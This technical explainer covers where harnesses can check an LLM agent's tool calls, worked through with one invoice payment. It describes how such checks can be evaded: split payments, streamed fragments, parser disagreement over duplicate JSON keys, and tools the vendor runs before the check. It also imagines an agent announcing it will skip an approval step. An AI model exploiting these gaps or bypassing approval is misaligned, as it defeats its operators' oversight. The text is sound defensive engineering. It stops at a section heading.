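# Where to intercept an LLM agent's tool call: model output, framework parsing and handler dispatch

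## What happens between a model's output and a tool's action?

An LLM agent is a large language model that software called a harness runs in a loop. The harness builds the model's input, parses part of the model's output as a request to use a tool, carries out the request with ordinary code, and returns the result to the model as new input. A tool can be anything a programmer can write a function for, such as a web search, a file edit or a bank payment. A framework is a library for building a harness.

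A language model only produces tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, so it cannot move money or delete a file by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code always has to turn the output into an action, and a developer can add a check to that code to stop bad actions. Choosing where to put the check is hard because the code works in several steps, and the information available to a check differs at each one.

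### One payment in six stages

Suppose a company's agent has a tool named `pay_invoice`, and an employee asks the agent to pay a supplier. The resulting tool call has an `invoice_id` of "A-17" and an `amount` of 120. The call passes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | The data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The model produces output tokens | Raw text: `{"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": "A-17", "amount": 120}}` |
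| Parsing | Software reads the text as a call | Structured block: a tool name and a set of arguments |
| Validation | Software compares the arguments with the tool's schema | Typed object: `invoice_id` is the string "A-17", `amount` is the number 120 |
| Dispatch | The harness looks up the tool and invokes its code | Function invocation: `pay_invoice("A-17", 120)` |
| Handler | The tool's code does its work | Payment request to the bank: 120 to the supplier |
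| Effect | The bank acts on the request | Changed balance: 880 where there was 1,000 |

When the model emits a tool call, the call is only a string of characters, which a program could print instead of executing. The model can produce it because its input describes the tool. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* explains that the API inserts tool definitions into the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, in a syntax the model was trained on. Each definition gives the tool's name, a description and a schema that lists its arguments and their types in JSON, a text format for structured data.

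Parsing turns the model's output text into a structured call. Developers who use a commercial API seldom see this step, because the provider's servers do it and return the parsed call. A company that runs its own model needs its own parser. Two programs can parse the same output as different calls (parser disagreement).

Validation would catch an amount of "all of it", since the schema asks for a number. Who performs the validation varies. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which calls reliably follow the schema, and describes the alternative as best effort. Its sample code parses the arguments and then calls the function, without validating them in between. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that the developer's code can return an error when a call lacks a required argument, and that the model will then retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

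Validation checks little beyond the form of the arguments. Both 120 and 1,200 pass as amounts unless the schema sets a maximum, and no schema records whether the company owes either sum. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. Here, `pay_invoice` could take only the invoice number and read the amount from the ledger, so that the model could not get the amount wrong.

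At dispatch, the harness looks up the tool's name and invokes the handler, the code that carries out the call. One of OpenAI's examples does this with a case statement that has a branch for each tool and an error for any other name. The handler then writes the payment request, using whatever bank credentials the company has given it. The model has no access to this code. Anthropic notes that Claude receives the schema and the result but never the implementation. A check that reads only names and arguments would also miss anything that appears only in the handler's code, such as an instruction to email a receipt to the address on the invoice.

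The harness can stop a payment by halting at any point before the handler sends its request, but once the bank has acted, someone has to ask for the money back.

Anthropic writes the loop around these stages as a `while` statement. The harness sends the conversation and the list of tools to the model. If the response has the stop reason `tool_use` and one or more call blocks, the harness runs each tool and returns the results in a new request. The loop ends when a response has any other stop reason, such as the end of the model's turn or a refusal. A blocked call also returns a result to the model, and the next response may contain the same request in another form. For example, a check that refuses any payment above 100 would stop a payment of 120 but then pass two payments of 60.

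Anthropic runs this kind of loop on its own servers for a few tools, including web search and code execution. These tools have usually finished running by the time the developer's code receives the response, so the developer's harness cannot stop them.

### The same call in three formats

Providers write calls down differently. In Anthropic's format the invoice payment looks like this:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "pay_invoice",
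 "input": {"invoice_id": "A-17", "amount": 120}}
```

OpenAI's Responses API returns this:

```json
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_01", "name": "pay_invoice",
 "arguments": "{\"invoice_id\": \"A-17\", \"amount\": 120}"}
```

And this is the request under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol by which harnesses call tools on separate servers, without the metadata that every MCP request also carries:

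```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "pay_invoice",
            "arguments": {"invoice_id": "A-17", "amount": 120}}}
```

Anthropic's block holds the arguments as an object that code can use directly. OpenAI's holds them as a JSON string, which the developer's code has to parse before it can compare the number 120 with anything. Parsing an OpenAI call therefore takes two steps, one on the provider's side and one in the harness. A check placed between those steps has to work on the raw string, while a later check can use the parsed values.

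The MCP message is written by the client, which is the harness's end of the connection, rather than by the model. In the message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model selects a tool and the client sends the `tools/call` request to the server. One payment can therefore exist in two formats during the same run. The harness receives a `tool_use` block from Anthropic, and its MCP client then builds a `tools/call` message, which should have the same name and arguments. The server looks up the tool again and runs the handler.

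The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also requires the server to validate the inputs again. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which the client may pass to the model. An out-of-range value or a breach of the business's rules produces an execution error, which the client should pass to the model so that it can correct the call. An MCP server for invoices could refuse 1,200 because it is out of range or breaks a business rule, even though the harness's validation had accepted it.

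### What a check can do to a call

An intercept point is a place where a check can observe, change or stop a tool call after the model emits it and before it takes effect. Many harnesses offer hooks at one or more of these points. A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed intercept point and whose result it may act on. The note *LLM frameworks should keep the tool loop optional* separates interventions around a single call, such as logging it or enforcing a budget, from decisions about what the model sees next and which tools it has. A hook can handle only the interventions around a single call, and whoever controls the loop makes the other decisions.

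A check at an intercept point can do four things with the invoice payment. It can observe the call, logging the tool's name and arguments and letting it through. It can deny the call. It can rewrite the arguments, for instance by lowering the amount to the sum in the ledger, in which case the handler runs with arguments that the model never produced. Or it can hold the call until a person approves it.

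Observation alone does not stop a tool call, and the log's value afterwards depends on whether anyone could have altered it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveyed 71 works related to recording and tracing what agents do, and found few reports of tamper-evident logs. The selection was curated, so other such work may exist, but log integrity is evidently not yet a routine concern.

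When a harness blocks a tool call, it also needs to tell the model. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) proposes rules for the code between a model's call and its execution. One requires the harness to return an error to the model for every refused call, so that the loop does not continue as if the call had succeeded. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard.

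The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the user the inputs before calling the server. The specification marks both with "SHOULD", but uses "MUST" for the server's duty to validate tool inputs. A harness can therefore comply with the protocol and still execute a call, such as one that pays an invoice, without asking anyone.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway, a proxy between the harness and its tool servers, that combines several of these powers. The gateway applies allow and deny lists, an approval workflow and a rate limit to each outgoing call, and writes an audit entry. It also scans the tool's response, which it can block, sanitise or only log. If the administrator supplies no list of allowed tools, the gateway allows all of them.

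### The older standard for an enforcing check

People were asking how far they could rely on such a check before language models existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a user with a legitimate account might write programs to get at other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor, in which the system compares every reference by any program to any other program, data or device with a list of what that user or program may do.

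The mechanism that implements the idea must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson gave a reason for each requirement. If a program can alter the mechanism, the mechanism's decisions are worthless. Any programs that run without it become part of the security apparatus and have to be just as tamper-proof and testable. And if nobody can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases, there is no basis for certifying the system.

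Anderson checked a computer of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement suspended, so the hardware did not check every reference. Treating GCOS III itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

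An agent's developer faces the same dilemma. If a hook runs before `pay_invoice` but none runs before a shell tool that can also reach the bank, the check misses any payments made through the shell. If the developer instead counts the whole harness as the check, it includes the parser, the framework and every plug-in, which nobody can test completely.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included complete mediation among their design principles in 1975. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their definition: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that no action may bypass the check. Agent researchers still build on the 1975 paper; Wang and colleagues used it as one of the fifteen works from which they began their search.

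A check can meet this standard and still let a bad payment through. Anderson described the permissions as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Such a matrix can record that the agent may pay invoices, but not whether invoice A-17 is genuine or whether the request came from the employee or from a sentence in a supplier's email.

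Anderson also saw little chance of retrofitting security to a system that was not designed for it. Das, by contrast, holds that a wrapper around the existing loop is enough to begin with, and that neither the model nor the tool servers need to change. That is plausible for handlers the developer owns, where one function can guard every route to the bank. Das concedes that the wrapper does not cover tools a vendor runs inside its own system. Das calls these tools an alternate path until the vendor exposes a hook, so a deployment that includes them does not have complete mediation.

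### What "before the tool call" can mean

Where to check a tool call depends on the runtime, so Das names a different place for each. Most descriptions of agent safeguards say only that the check comes "before the tool call", as if that were one moment. With Anthropic's Messages API, the check goes after the application has assembled the content blocks and before it runs a function from its table. With MCP, the check goes around the client method that sends the request. For an agent that operates a screen, it goes inside the controller that turns the model's actions into operating-system events, just before the controller sends each event.

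Even within a single format, a check described as running "before the tool call" could run at several different moments. OpenAI can stream a call to the developer in pieces, starting with an event that contains the tool's name, followed by fragments of the argument string and then an event that contains the whole call. A check that uses only the name can detect a payment but not its amount, and one that reads the fragments may find 120 when the finished string will contain 1200. For this reason, Das forbids executing a tool based on a partial call. Even once the string is complete, the harness still has to parse it and perhaps validate it, and other code may change the values before the handler starts. If the tool is on an MCP server, "before" can also mean before the client sends its message or before the server's handler contacts the bank. Only some of these moments come after the last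 point at which the amount can change.

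## What can a check on the model's raw output see and change?

The earliest place to check a tool call is the model's response, before the harness acts on any of it. With a commercial API, the check reads text and call blocks that the provider has already parsed, while a company that runs its own model can check the plain text. In both cases, nothing has been sent to the bank yet, so the check can still discard the payment call and anything else in the response.

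### A payment that arrives in two pieces

Many harnesses stream the response so that users can read it as the model writes it. A streamed tool call arrives as fragments of its argument string. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes how to reassemble them. The harness starts with an empty string when the call block opens, appends each fragment, and parses the result when the block closes.

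Suppose the company refuses any payment above 100, and the call for invoice A-17 arrives like this:

```
fragment 1:  {"invoice_id": "A-17", "amount": 12
fragment 2:  0}
```

A check that reads the amount after the first fragment finds 12 and approves the payment, but after the second fragment it would find 120 and refuse. A JSON number has no closing mark, so the check can't tell that the number is complete until the comma or brace after it arrives.

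A check can sometimes safely refuse a call before it is complete. The tool's name arrives before the arguments, so a rule that forbids `pay_invoice` altogether can apply at once. The check has to wait for the whole call before it can approve a payment.

Waiting means buffering the fragments until the call is complete. This rarely delays the payment itself, because the handler needs all of its arguments anyway. It does delay anything that would have used the fragments earlier, such as a screen that shows the arguments as they arrive. In the forum post *Tool call streaming doesn't stream*, a developer using OpenAI's API expected a fragment about every 25 milliseconds. At that pace, the 37 characters of arguments for invoice A-17 would take perhaps half a second. With strict schema enforcement switched on, the developer instead got every fragment at once after about three seconds. This is one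 complaint from 2024, but it gives an idea of what a user notices when something upstream holds the fragments back.

A check has to wait longer for long arguments. By default, Anthropic buffers each argument's value on its servers and validates it before sending it, so no part of a long document appears until the model has finished writing it. Developers can set `eager_input_streaming` to remove the wait, but this also removes the validation, so the assembled string may be invalid JSON. Judging fragments is unsafe under either setting because they can break in the middle of words, and Anthropic says only that the eager setting typically produces fewer of these breaks.

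dottxt, a company that sells software for structured generation, offers something in between. Its server can send a structured response one field at a time, so the 12 would not arrive without its 0. dottxt suggests that work such as dispatching can begin as soon as the relevant field lands. For a payment that would be too early, because a rule that compares the amount with the ledger needs the invoice number and the amount together.

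A response can also stop halfway through an argument because it has reached its token limit. Anthropic tells developers to check the stop reason and decide whether to retry with a higher limit or repair the partial input. Repair is a bad idea for payments, because if the response stopped just after the 12, adding the missing brace would produce a well-formed call to pay 12.

### What the response contains and what it lacks

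The handler receives only the call, `pay_invoice("A-17", 120)`. A check on the model's raw output can also read any text before the call, such as "The supplier's email asks for immediate payment, so I will skip the approval step," and the model's reasoning if the provider exposes it. Later checks get this text only if the harness passes it on. The text may not give the model's real reason for the call, but a stated plan to skip approval is a good reason to stop the payment and ask somebody.

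The response also shows which calls the model proposed together. OpenAI advises developers to assume that a response holds several. If it holds two payments of 60 for invoice A-17, a check on the whole response can add them up and refuse both. Setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits each response to one call, but the second payment may then appear in the next response, so the check still needs a record of the first.

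Cheaper models sometimes write a tool call as ordinary text in the middle of a reply, and only a check on the raw output can see such a call. *Streaming Tool-Call Guard*, from the small framework Warlock.js, describes one way to recover these calls. When the guard finds an opening brace in the stream, it holds the text back until the brace closes, up to 4,096 bytes by default. If the text names one of the agent's tools and the arguments fit that tool's schema, the guard removes the text from the reply and turns it into a real call, marked as having come from text. Anything else goes through to the user. According to Warlock.js, the pause is typically under a second, for less than a kilobyte of text.

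The guard in Warlock.js is meant to keep stray JSON off customers' screens, but it also turns that JSON into calls that the harness executes. If an employee asks what a payment request looks like and the model answers with an example that uses invoice A-17, the example meets the guard's conditions and the harness would pay the invoice. A security check that ran before the guard and looked only at call blocks would miss this call. The check therefore has to cover recovered calls too, and a developer could use the mark that the guard puts on them to require a person's approval for any that spend money. When a model produces the same call as both text and a call block, Warlock.js drops the duplicate only if the two match exactly. If the arguments differ slightly, both calls run.

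The response lacks other facts about the payment. It contains the name `pay_invoice`, but the harness hasn't looked it up yet and might find either a test version or the live one. If the schema has an optional bank account argument and the model omits it, the handler may fill in a default after the check has run. The call also doesn't show which employee made the request or how much that person may spend. A check can get these facts from elsewhere in the harness, but the harness will do the same work again at dispatch.

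In *Recommended architecture for safe MCP tool execution in LiveKit agents*, a forum thread about a framework for voice agents, a developer asked where to validate schemas, check permissions and enforce an organisation's policies before an MCP tool runs. The reply said that LiveKit had nothing built in for this, but that the developer could intercept calls in the method that streams the model's output. The sample code logs each call's name and arguments and then passes every chunk on unchanged, so it would record a payment of 120 and let it through. To turn it into a real check, the developer would have to hold back the chunks that make up a call and find out who was asking from another source.

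### Rewriting the response changes the history

If a check edits a response and the harness stores the edited version, the model receives the edit as its own output in the next request. Suppose the model misreads an invoice and generates a call to pay 1,200, and the check corrects the stored call to 120. The history then shows only a call to pay 120, so the model can't detect its mistake. If the check instead changes only what the handler receives, the history shows a call to pay 1,200 followed by a receipt for 120, and the model might try to pay the remaining 1,080.

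For its reasoning models, OpenAI requires the harness to send back any reasoning items from the response along with the tool's output. If a check corrects a call from 1,200 to 120, the corrected call could therefore appear next to the reasoning that led to 1,200.

Deleting parts of the history also causes mechanical problems. When a response mixes the developer's tools with tools that run on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic's *Server tools* requires one result for each of the developer's calls. When a long turn pauses and resumes, the harness has to keep all the paused responses in order. Leaving one out loses its work and can make the API reject the request. In September 2025 Anthropic told developers they could modify a paused response to interrupt the conversation, but the current guide describes only sending it back unchanged.

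The simplest option is to leave the model's call in the history and answer it with an error, as Das proposes for every refused call. The history then accurately shows the model's call for 1,200 and the harness's refusal. No edit can recall text that the harness has already streamed to the user.

### Constrained decoding

Providers can also prevent some bad calls while the model is writing them. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. Constrained decoding stops the sampler from picking tokens that would break a given format. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes this for tool calls. When a developer marks a tool as strict, Anthropic compiles its schema into a grammar and guarantees that the arguments match the schema and that the tool's name is one of those on offer. If the schema requires `amount` to be a number, the model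 can follow `"amount": ` with a digit but not a quotation mark, so it can't write "all of it".

Enforcing a tool's schema ensures that a call has the right form, but not that the call is permitted. For a shell tool whose only argument is a string, almost any command matches the schema.

Providers differ on how much a schema can enforce. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numerical minimums and maximums as unsupported, including for strict tools, and the API rejects a schema that uses them. Most of Anthropic's software helpers work around this by moving the limit into the field's description, where the model can read it but the sampler does not enforce it. Some helpers then check the finished output against the original limit.

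OpenAI supports setting a maximum for a number in the schema. If an invoice is for 120, a maximum of 100 would keep the model from writing 120, but the model could write 100 instead of reporting that the invoice is too large. The supplier would then be paid 20 too little. OpenAI warns that schema-compliant output can still contain mistakes, and that a model may invent values when its input is unrelated to the schema.

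A developer can use this as a limited permission check by listing the invoices that this employee may pay as the only allowed values of `invoice_id`. The list is fixed when the harness sends the request. A new list changes the schema, so Anthropic has to compile the grammar again, which delays the first request that uses it. Anthropic also does not guarantee that a returned value will match the capitalisation in the list, and a mismatch raises no error, so two accounts whose names differ only in capitalisation could be confused.

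The guarantee has exceptions. A refusal or a token limit can leave output that does not match the schema, and Anthropic accepts at most 20 strict tools per request. OpenAI disables strict mode when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn. If a request to OpenAI's Responses API does not set strict mode, OpenAI tries to convert the schema. Where it cannot, it falls back to best effort, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the response. The harness should therefore still validate the arguments. The guarantee also does not cover calls that reach the handler without a model turn, because they never pass through the sampler.

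### Hosted tools may run before the harness hears of them

With a hosted tool, the provider usually runs the call before the developer's check can read it. When Claude searches the web, Anthropic's API runs the search and returns the call and its result in the same response. Anthropic explains that this can happen several times within one request. If the model put a supplier's bank details into a search query, the harness would detect them only after the search had run. With streaming, the call arrives before its result, but the API still runs the search without waiting for the harness's approval.

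Anthropic documents two exceptions. If the model calls a hosted tool and one of the developer's own tools together, the API returns both calls and runs the hosted one only after the harness sends back the result of the developer's tool. A check can therefore read a web address before it is fetched, and can prevent the fetch by not continuing the turn. The API may also pause a long turn with a hosted call still waiting, which the harness recognises by its missing result.

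Neither exception is much use as a safeguard, because the developer cannot choose when it occurs. The dependable controls are those the developer sets before the request, such as a list of domains the tool may reach or a maximum number of uses.

OpenAI gives developers more control over remote MCP tools, which its servers call on the developer's behalf. By default, the API requests approval for each call before sharing data with the MCP server, and the request shows the tool's name and arguments. If `pay_invoice` ran on such a server, the harness would receive the arguments "A-17" and 120, and the payment would wait for approval.

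With `require_approval` set to "never", the harness instead receives a single item containing both the arguments and the server's output, after the 120 has been paid. Das's description of vendor-run tools as an alternate path around the check fits this setting much better than the default. Developers can also waive approval for particular tools, so a company could let the agent look up invoices without approval but still require it for each payment.

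### Waiting for the final reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), by Dongrui Liu, Yu Li, Zhonghao Yang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, puts the check at the end of the run instead. The system records the agent's tool calls without interfering, then holds back the final reply. A small language model that the team trained to recognise unsafe behaviour reads the whole record and the draft reply, and the system then releases or blocks the reply.

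They give two practical reasons. A long task can involve dozens or hundreds of successive calls, and the delay from checking each one would add up. Agent frameworks also offer developers very different hooks, but the widely used frameworks all let a check run just before the final reply. They also argue that some dangers show only across several steps. That is a good reason to give a guard the whole record, but a harness could also provide that record just before a payment.

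The team tested the guard on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on the GLM-5.1 model. They kept only cases where the final reply itself causes the harm, for example by revealing private content. The table shows how many unsafe replies still reached the user under each guard.

| Test set | Cases | No guard | Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Llama-Guard-3-8B | AgentDoG 1.5 (0.8B) | AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) |
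|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard (leaked prompts and instructions) | 260 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench | 35 | 33 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

The larger AgentDoG model, with 4 billion parameters, helped on all three sets, but nearly two thirds of the AgentHazard leaks still got through, and Llama-Guard did slightly better on CIK-Bench. The best two results on ClawSafety differ by one reply. The comparison also counts only unsafe replies, so a guard that blocked every reply would get a perfect score of zero. Judging how much a guard would hinder users also requires a count of the safe replies it wrongly blocks.

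Liu and colleagues report that AgentDoG's first token arrives in under a second, but the harness has to wait for the verdict. The larger AgentDoG model writes roughly 380 to 490 tokens of analysis and judgment at about 0.02 seconds each, which takes 8 to 10 seconds per reply. Llama-Guard answers in three or four tokens, or about a tenth of a second, so it could check roughly a hundred separate calls in that time. The team's argument about delay is therefore sound for AgentDoG but much weaker for a guard with answers as short as Llama-Guard's, although Llama-Guard caught nothing on AgentHazard.

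By the time the guard reads a draft such as "I have paid invoice A-17", the bank already has the payment request. Blocking the reply would not bring back the 120, and the employee, not knowing about the payment, might pay again. Nor would blocking a reply undo an email the agent has sent or a file it has deleted. In ClawSafety's financial cases, the scoring counts a reply as unsafe if it indicates that the agent completed a harmful transaction. A guard can therefore improve the score by blocking that reply, even if the payment has gone through.

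The team acknowledges this limit. They kept only 35 CIK-Bench cases because many of the original attacks do their harm through earlier actions, and they recommend adding checks before selected tool calls, permission rules and human approval for high-risk actions. For `pay_invoice`, stopping a bad payment would depend entirely on those additions.

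## How does output become a tool call, and how can two readers of it disagree?

A check placed just before `pay_invoice` runs only if the parser, the program that reads the model's output, has recognised a call to `pay_invoice`. If the parser reads 1,200 where the model wrote 120, the check runs on the wrong amount. The check and the handler may also use different parsers, so the handler may make a different payment from the one the check approved.

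### Who does the parsing

With a commercial API, the provider's server parses the output, and the developer can neither inspect nor replace the parser. A company that runs its own model usually puts it behind an inference server, such as the popular open-source vLLM, which passes requests to the model and returns its output. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists more than twenty parsers, most of which each handle a single family of models. The developer picks a parser when starting the server or supplies a new one as a plug-in. A framework can also search the model's plain text for calls itself, as the Warlock.js guard does.

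Model families need separate parsers because they write calls differently. For the invoice payment, the Hermes models from Nous Research write a JSON object between an opening tag and a closing tag. Other models write something that looks like a line of Python:

```python
[pay_invoice(invoice_id='A-17', amount=120)]
```

vLLM notes that there is no consensus on which tokens should open and close a call in this format, and that the Llama 3.2 models emit none. Its parser for the format therefore can't handle a response that mixes calls with other text.

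Constrained decoding makes output easier to parse, and vLLM always uses it when the developer requires a tool call or names the tool to call. For a named tool, vLLM guarantees a "validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". When calling a tool is optional, the constraint applies only if the developer has marked at least one tool as strict. Otherwise the parser extracts calls from unconstrained text, so the arguments may occasionally be malformed or violate the schema.

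### One parser, step by step

vLLM's parser for Hermes models is short enough to follow from start to finish. Suppose the model writes "I will pay the supplier now", then the opening tag, then this object, then the closing tag:

```json
{"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": "A-17", "amount": 120}}
```

According to vLLM's source code, the parser handles a complete response like this:

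1. It searches the output for the opening tag. If there isn't one, it returns the whole output as ordinary text.
2. It takes the text between each opening tag and the next closing tag. If the last closing tag is missing, it takes everything up to the end of the output.
3. It parses each piece as JSON with Python's standard library.
4. It reads the tool's name and arguments from each object, and writes the arguments out again as a new JSON string.
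5. It returns the calls, along with any text that came before the first opening tag.

The parser discards any text between or after the calls. If the model added "I skipped the approval step" after the closing tag, a check on the raw output would receive that sentence, but a check on the parsed response would not.

If anything goes wrong in steps 2 to 5, the parser returns the whole output as text, with no calls. A missing brace in one call therefore cancels every other call in the response. This is fairly safe for payments because no money goes to the wrong place, though the user may see raw JSON and the invoice stays unpaid.

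As with OpenAI's format, the harness then has to parse the arguments string again. vLLM's sample code passes the result straight to the function.

When vLLM streams a response, it runs different code, which finds the tool's name with a text search and forwards the arguments exactly as the model wrote them, without parsing them as JSON. The steps above would turn a call with malformed arguments into plain text, but with streaming it can reach the harness as a call, and the harness has to detect the error itself.

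Two parsers with the same name can also differ. vllm-mlx, a separate project from vLLM, has its own `hermes` parser, which includes a pattern for JSON calls without tags. vLLM's parser returns an untagged example of a payment request as text, but the vllm-mlx pattern matches it, so the harness might receive it as a real payment, as with the Warlock.js guard. Parser names are also inconsistent across documentation. NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software lists vLLM's name for the Qwen2.5 format as `qwen2_5`, but vLLM's instructions are to select `hermes` for those models. A developer who moves an agent from one server to another can't assume that the same setting produces the same calls.

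### Failures that raise no error

Red Hat, which sells software for running models, describes several parsing failures that leave nothing obvious in the logs. A parser built for one model's tags will miss calls from a model that writes no tags. If the missed call was a payment, the payment never happens and the agent continues without it.

A parser may also expect the label "arguments" when the model has written "parameters". Red Hat warns that the parser can then pass on empty or wrong values. This would probably do no harm with `pay_invoice`, because validation should reject a call with no invoice number. The danger is much greater with a tool that pays all due invoices and takes the supplier's name as an optional argument, because it would pay every supplier if the parser lost the name.

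Parsers handle the wrong label differently. If "arguments" is missing, vLLM's Hermes parser raises an error and returns the output as text. The Llama parser in EasyDeL, another open-source library, accepts both labels. The same output could therefore become no call, a correct call or a call with empty arguments.

Some parsers keep only the first call in a response. Suppose a response contains one call to pay invoice A-17 and a second to mark it as paid in the ledger. If the parser drops the second call, the bank sends the money but the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, so someone may pay it again. A check on each parsed call can't prevent this, because the payment is correct and the dropped call never reaches the check.

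The last failure Red Hat describes can occur when a parser does not separate the model's reasoning from its call. If the model first misreads the invoice as 1,200 and then corrects itself before writing the call, the parser can still take the 1,200 from the reasoning. The result looks like an ordinary payment call, so only a check against the ledger would catch it.

Some parsers deliberately search the model's reasoning for calls. vLLM's parser for the xLAM models accepts JSON lists inside thinking tags and in code blocks, because those models put their calls in several places. Such a parser could fail to distinguish a payment the model considered and rejected from one it meant to make. For some other model families, vLLM handles the reasoning with a separate parser. Developers also often ask models to write text before and after calls. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, an older model, suggests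 instructing the model to plan extensively before each call and reflect on the results afterwards.

Red Hat gives no figures for how often any of this happens, but vLLM's documentation lists some of the contributing problems as known issues: Llama 3 doesn't support several calls in one response, Mistral 7B has trouble writing them correctly, and Llama models sometimes write a list as a string. Red Hat adds that changing the model, or even making a small update to it, can break a parser. A developer should therefore treat a new model version as a change to the harness, and run saved outputs through the parser again before letting the agent make payments.

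### One object, two amounts

When two programs read the same output as different calls, the result is parser disagreement. Suppose the model produces these arguments, either by mistake or because a supplier's email contained them:

```json
{"invoice_id": "A-17", "amount": 120, "amount": 1200}
```

The object contains the name `amount` twice. In the internet standard RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, Bray (2017) writes that names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which discourages duplicates without forbidding them. Bray describes the behaviour of software that receives duplicates as unpredictable. Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return every pair.

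Suppose the company owes 120 on invoice A-17, and the check approves a payment only if its amount matches the ledger. The result depends on which value each program keeps.

| Check keeps | Handler keeps | Check's decision | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (120) | First (120) | Approve | 120 |
| First (120) | Last (1,200) | Approve | 1,200 |
| Last (1,200) | First (120) | Refuse | 0 |
| Last (1,200) | Last (1,200) | Refuse | 0 |
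| Neither, reports an error | Either | Refuse | 0 |

In the second row, the check works exactly as its developer intended and the supplier still receives ten times too much.

Widely used software has differed in this way. The blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013) quotes the rule in ECMAScript, the standard behind JavaScript, that a later value overwrites an earlier one. Hatlen (2017), in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that the MySQL database kept only the first value. A company that checked the amount through MySQL at that time and used a handler written in JavaScript would have been in the second row of the table.

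Crockford (2013), who wrote the earlier JSON specification, proposed in *JSON Duplicate Keys* that a parser should reject duplicate keys and that any parser that accepted them must use the last one. The 2017 standard did not adopt his rule. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, pointed out that a parallel standard, ECMA-404, doesn't require unique names at all. The Internet Engineering Task Force rejected the report the next day and left the wording unchanged.

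vLLM's Hermes parser shows how the problem can come and go within a single agent. For a complete response, Python's library keeps the last amount, and the parser writes out a new string with only 1200 in it. Every later program reads 1200, and the check refuses the payment. For a streamed response, vLLM forwards the model's own text with both amounts. A check that keeps the first value would then approve 120, and a handler that keeps the last would pay 1,200. A developer who tested the check only with complete responses would not find the fault.

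### Other ways to read one call differently

Large numbers cause similar trouble. According to Bray's standard, programs can rely on agreeing about whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion (2^53 − 1), because many store numbers in a format that is exact only to that point. A program that uses this format reads the account number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, which may belong to someone else. Writing account numbers as strings avoids this.

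Some formats write each argument as bare text between tags, so the parser has to choose a type. vllm-mlx tries to read values as JSON or as Python. JSON allows exponents, so a parser that tried JSON first without consulting the schema would turn the invoice number 12E3 into the number 12,000. A check on the original text would then look up a different invoice from the one the tool uses.

The same string can also be written in several ways. In JSON, `"\u0041-17"` and `"A-17"` are the same value, because `\u0041` is an escaped letter A. Bray warns that programs that compare strings without converting the escapes may wrongly find them unequal. For example, a check that searched the raw text for a blocked invoice, A-17, would miss the escaped form. Unicode, the standard for representing text, can also store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and parsing JSON does not make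 the two equal. Two suppliers' names could therefore look identical on the approval screen but fail to match in a blocklist.

Defaults and aliases cause disagreements even when both programs parse the text identically. If `currency` is missing and the check defaults to euros but the handler defaults to dollars, the check approves a different sum from the one the handler uses. If `pay_invoice` and an older name, `settle_invoice`, lead to the same handler, a rule that names only `pay_invoice` doesn't cover calls that use the older name.

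### The same problem on networks

Ptacek and Newsham (1998) probably gave the first full account of this kind of disagreement in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, although they note that Vern Paxson described several of the same attacks at about the same time. They studied network intrusion detection systems, which copy the traffic on a network and search it for signs of an attack. The receiving computer processes the traffic separately, so an attacker can exploit any difference between the two readings.

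Their example of overlapping fragments closely resembles the duplicate amount. A network can split a message into fragments, and two fragments may contain different data for the same position in the message. When Ptacek and Newsham tried this on several operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while 4.4BSD preferred the newer data in some kinds of overlap. A monitor that doesn't know which system the recipient runs can't tell which message the recipient received. Ptacek and Newsham also tested four of the most popular commercial monitors, and all were vulnerable to every class of attack they tried.

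Making the monitor stricter did not solve the problem. A stricter monitor accepts less data that the recipient rejects, so an attacker has fewer chances to add harmless-looking text that only the monitor reads. But it also rejects more data that the recipient accepts, and the attacker can hide the harmful part there.

A check in the path of a tool call can refuse an ambiguous message or replace it with an unambiguous one. The passive monitors of 1998 could only predict how the recipient would interpret such a message. A tool check has the same limitation if it reads a copy of the model's output while the harness acts on the original.

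### When the parser itself runs code

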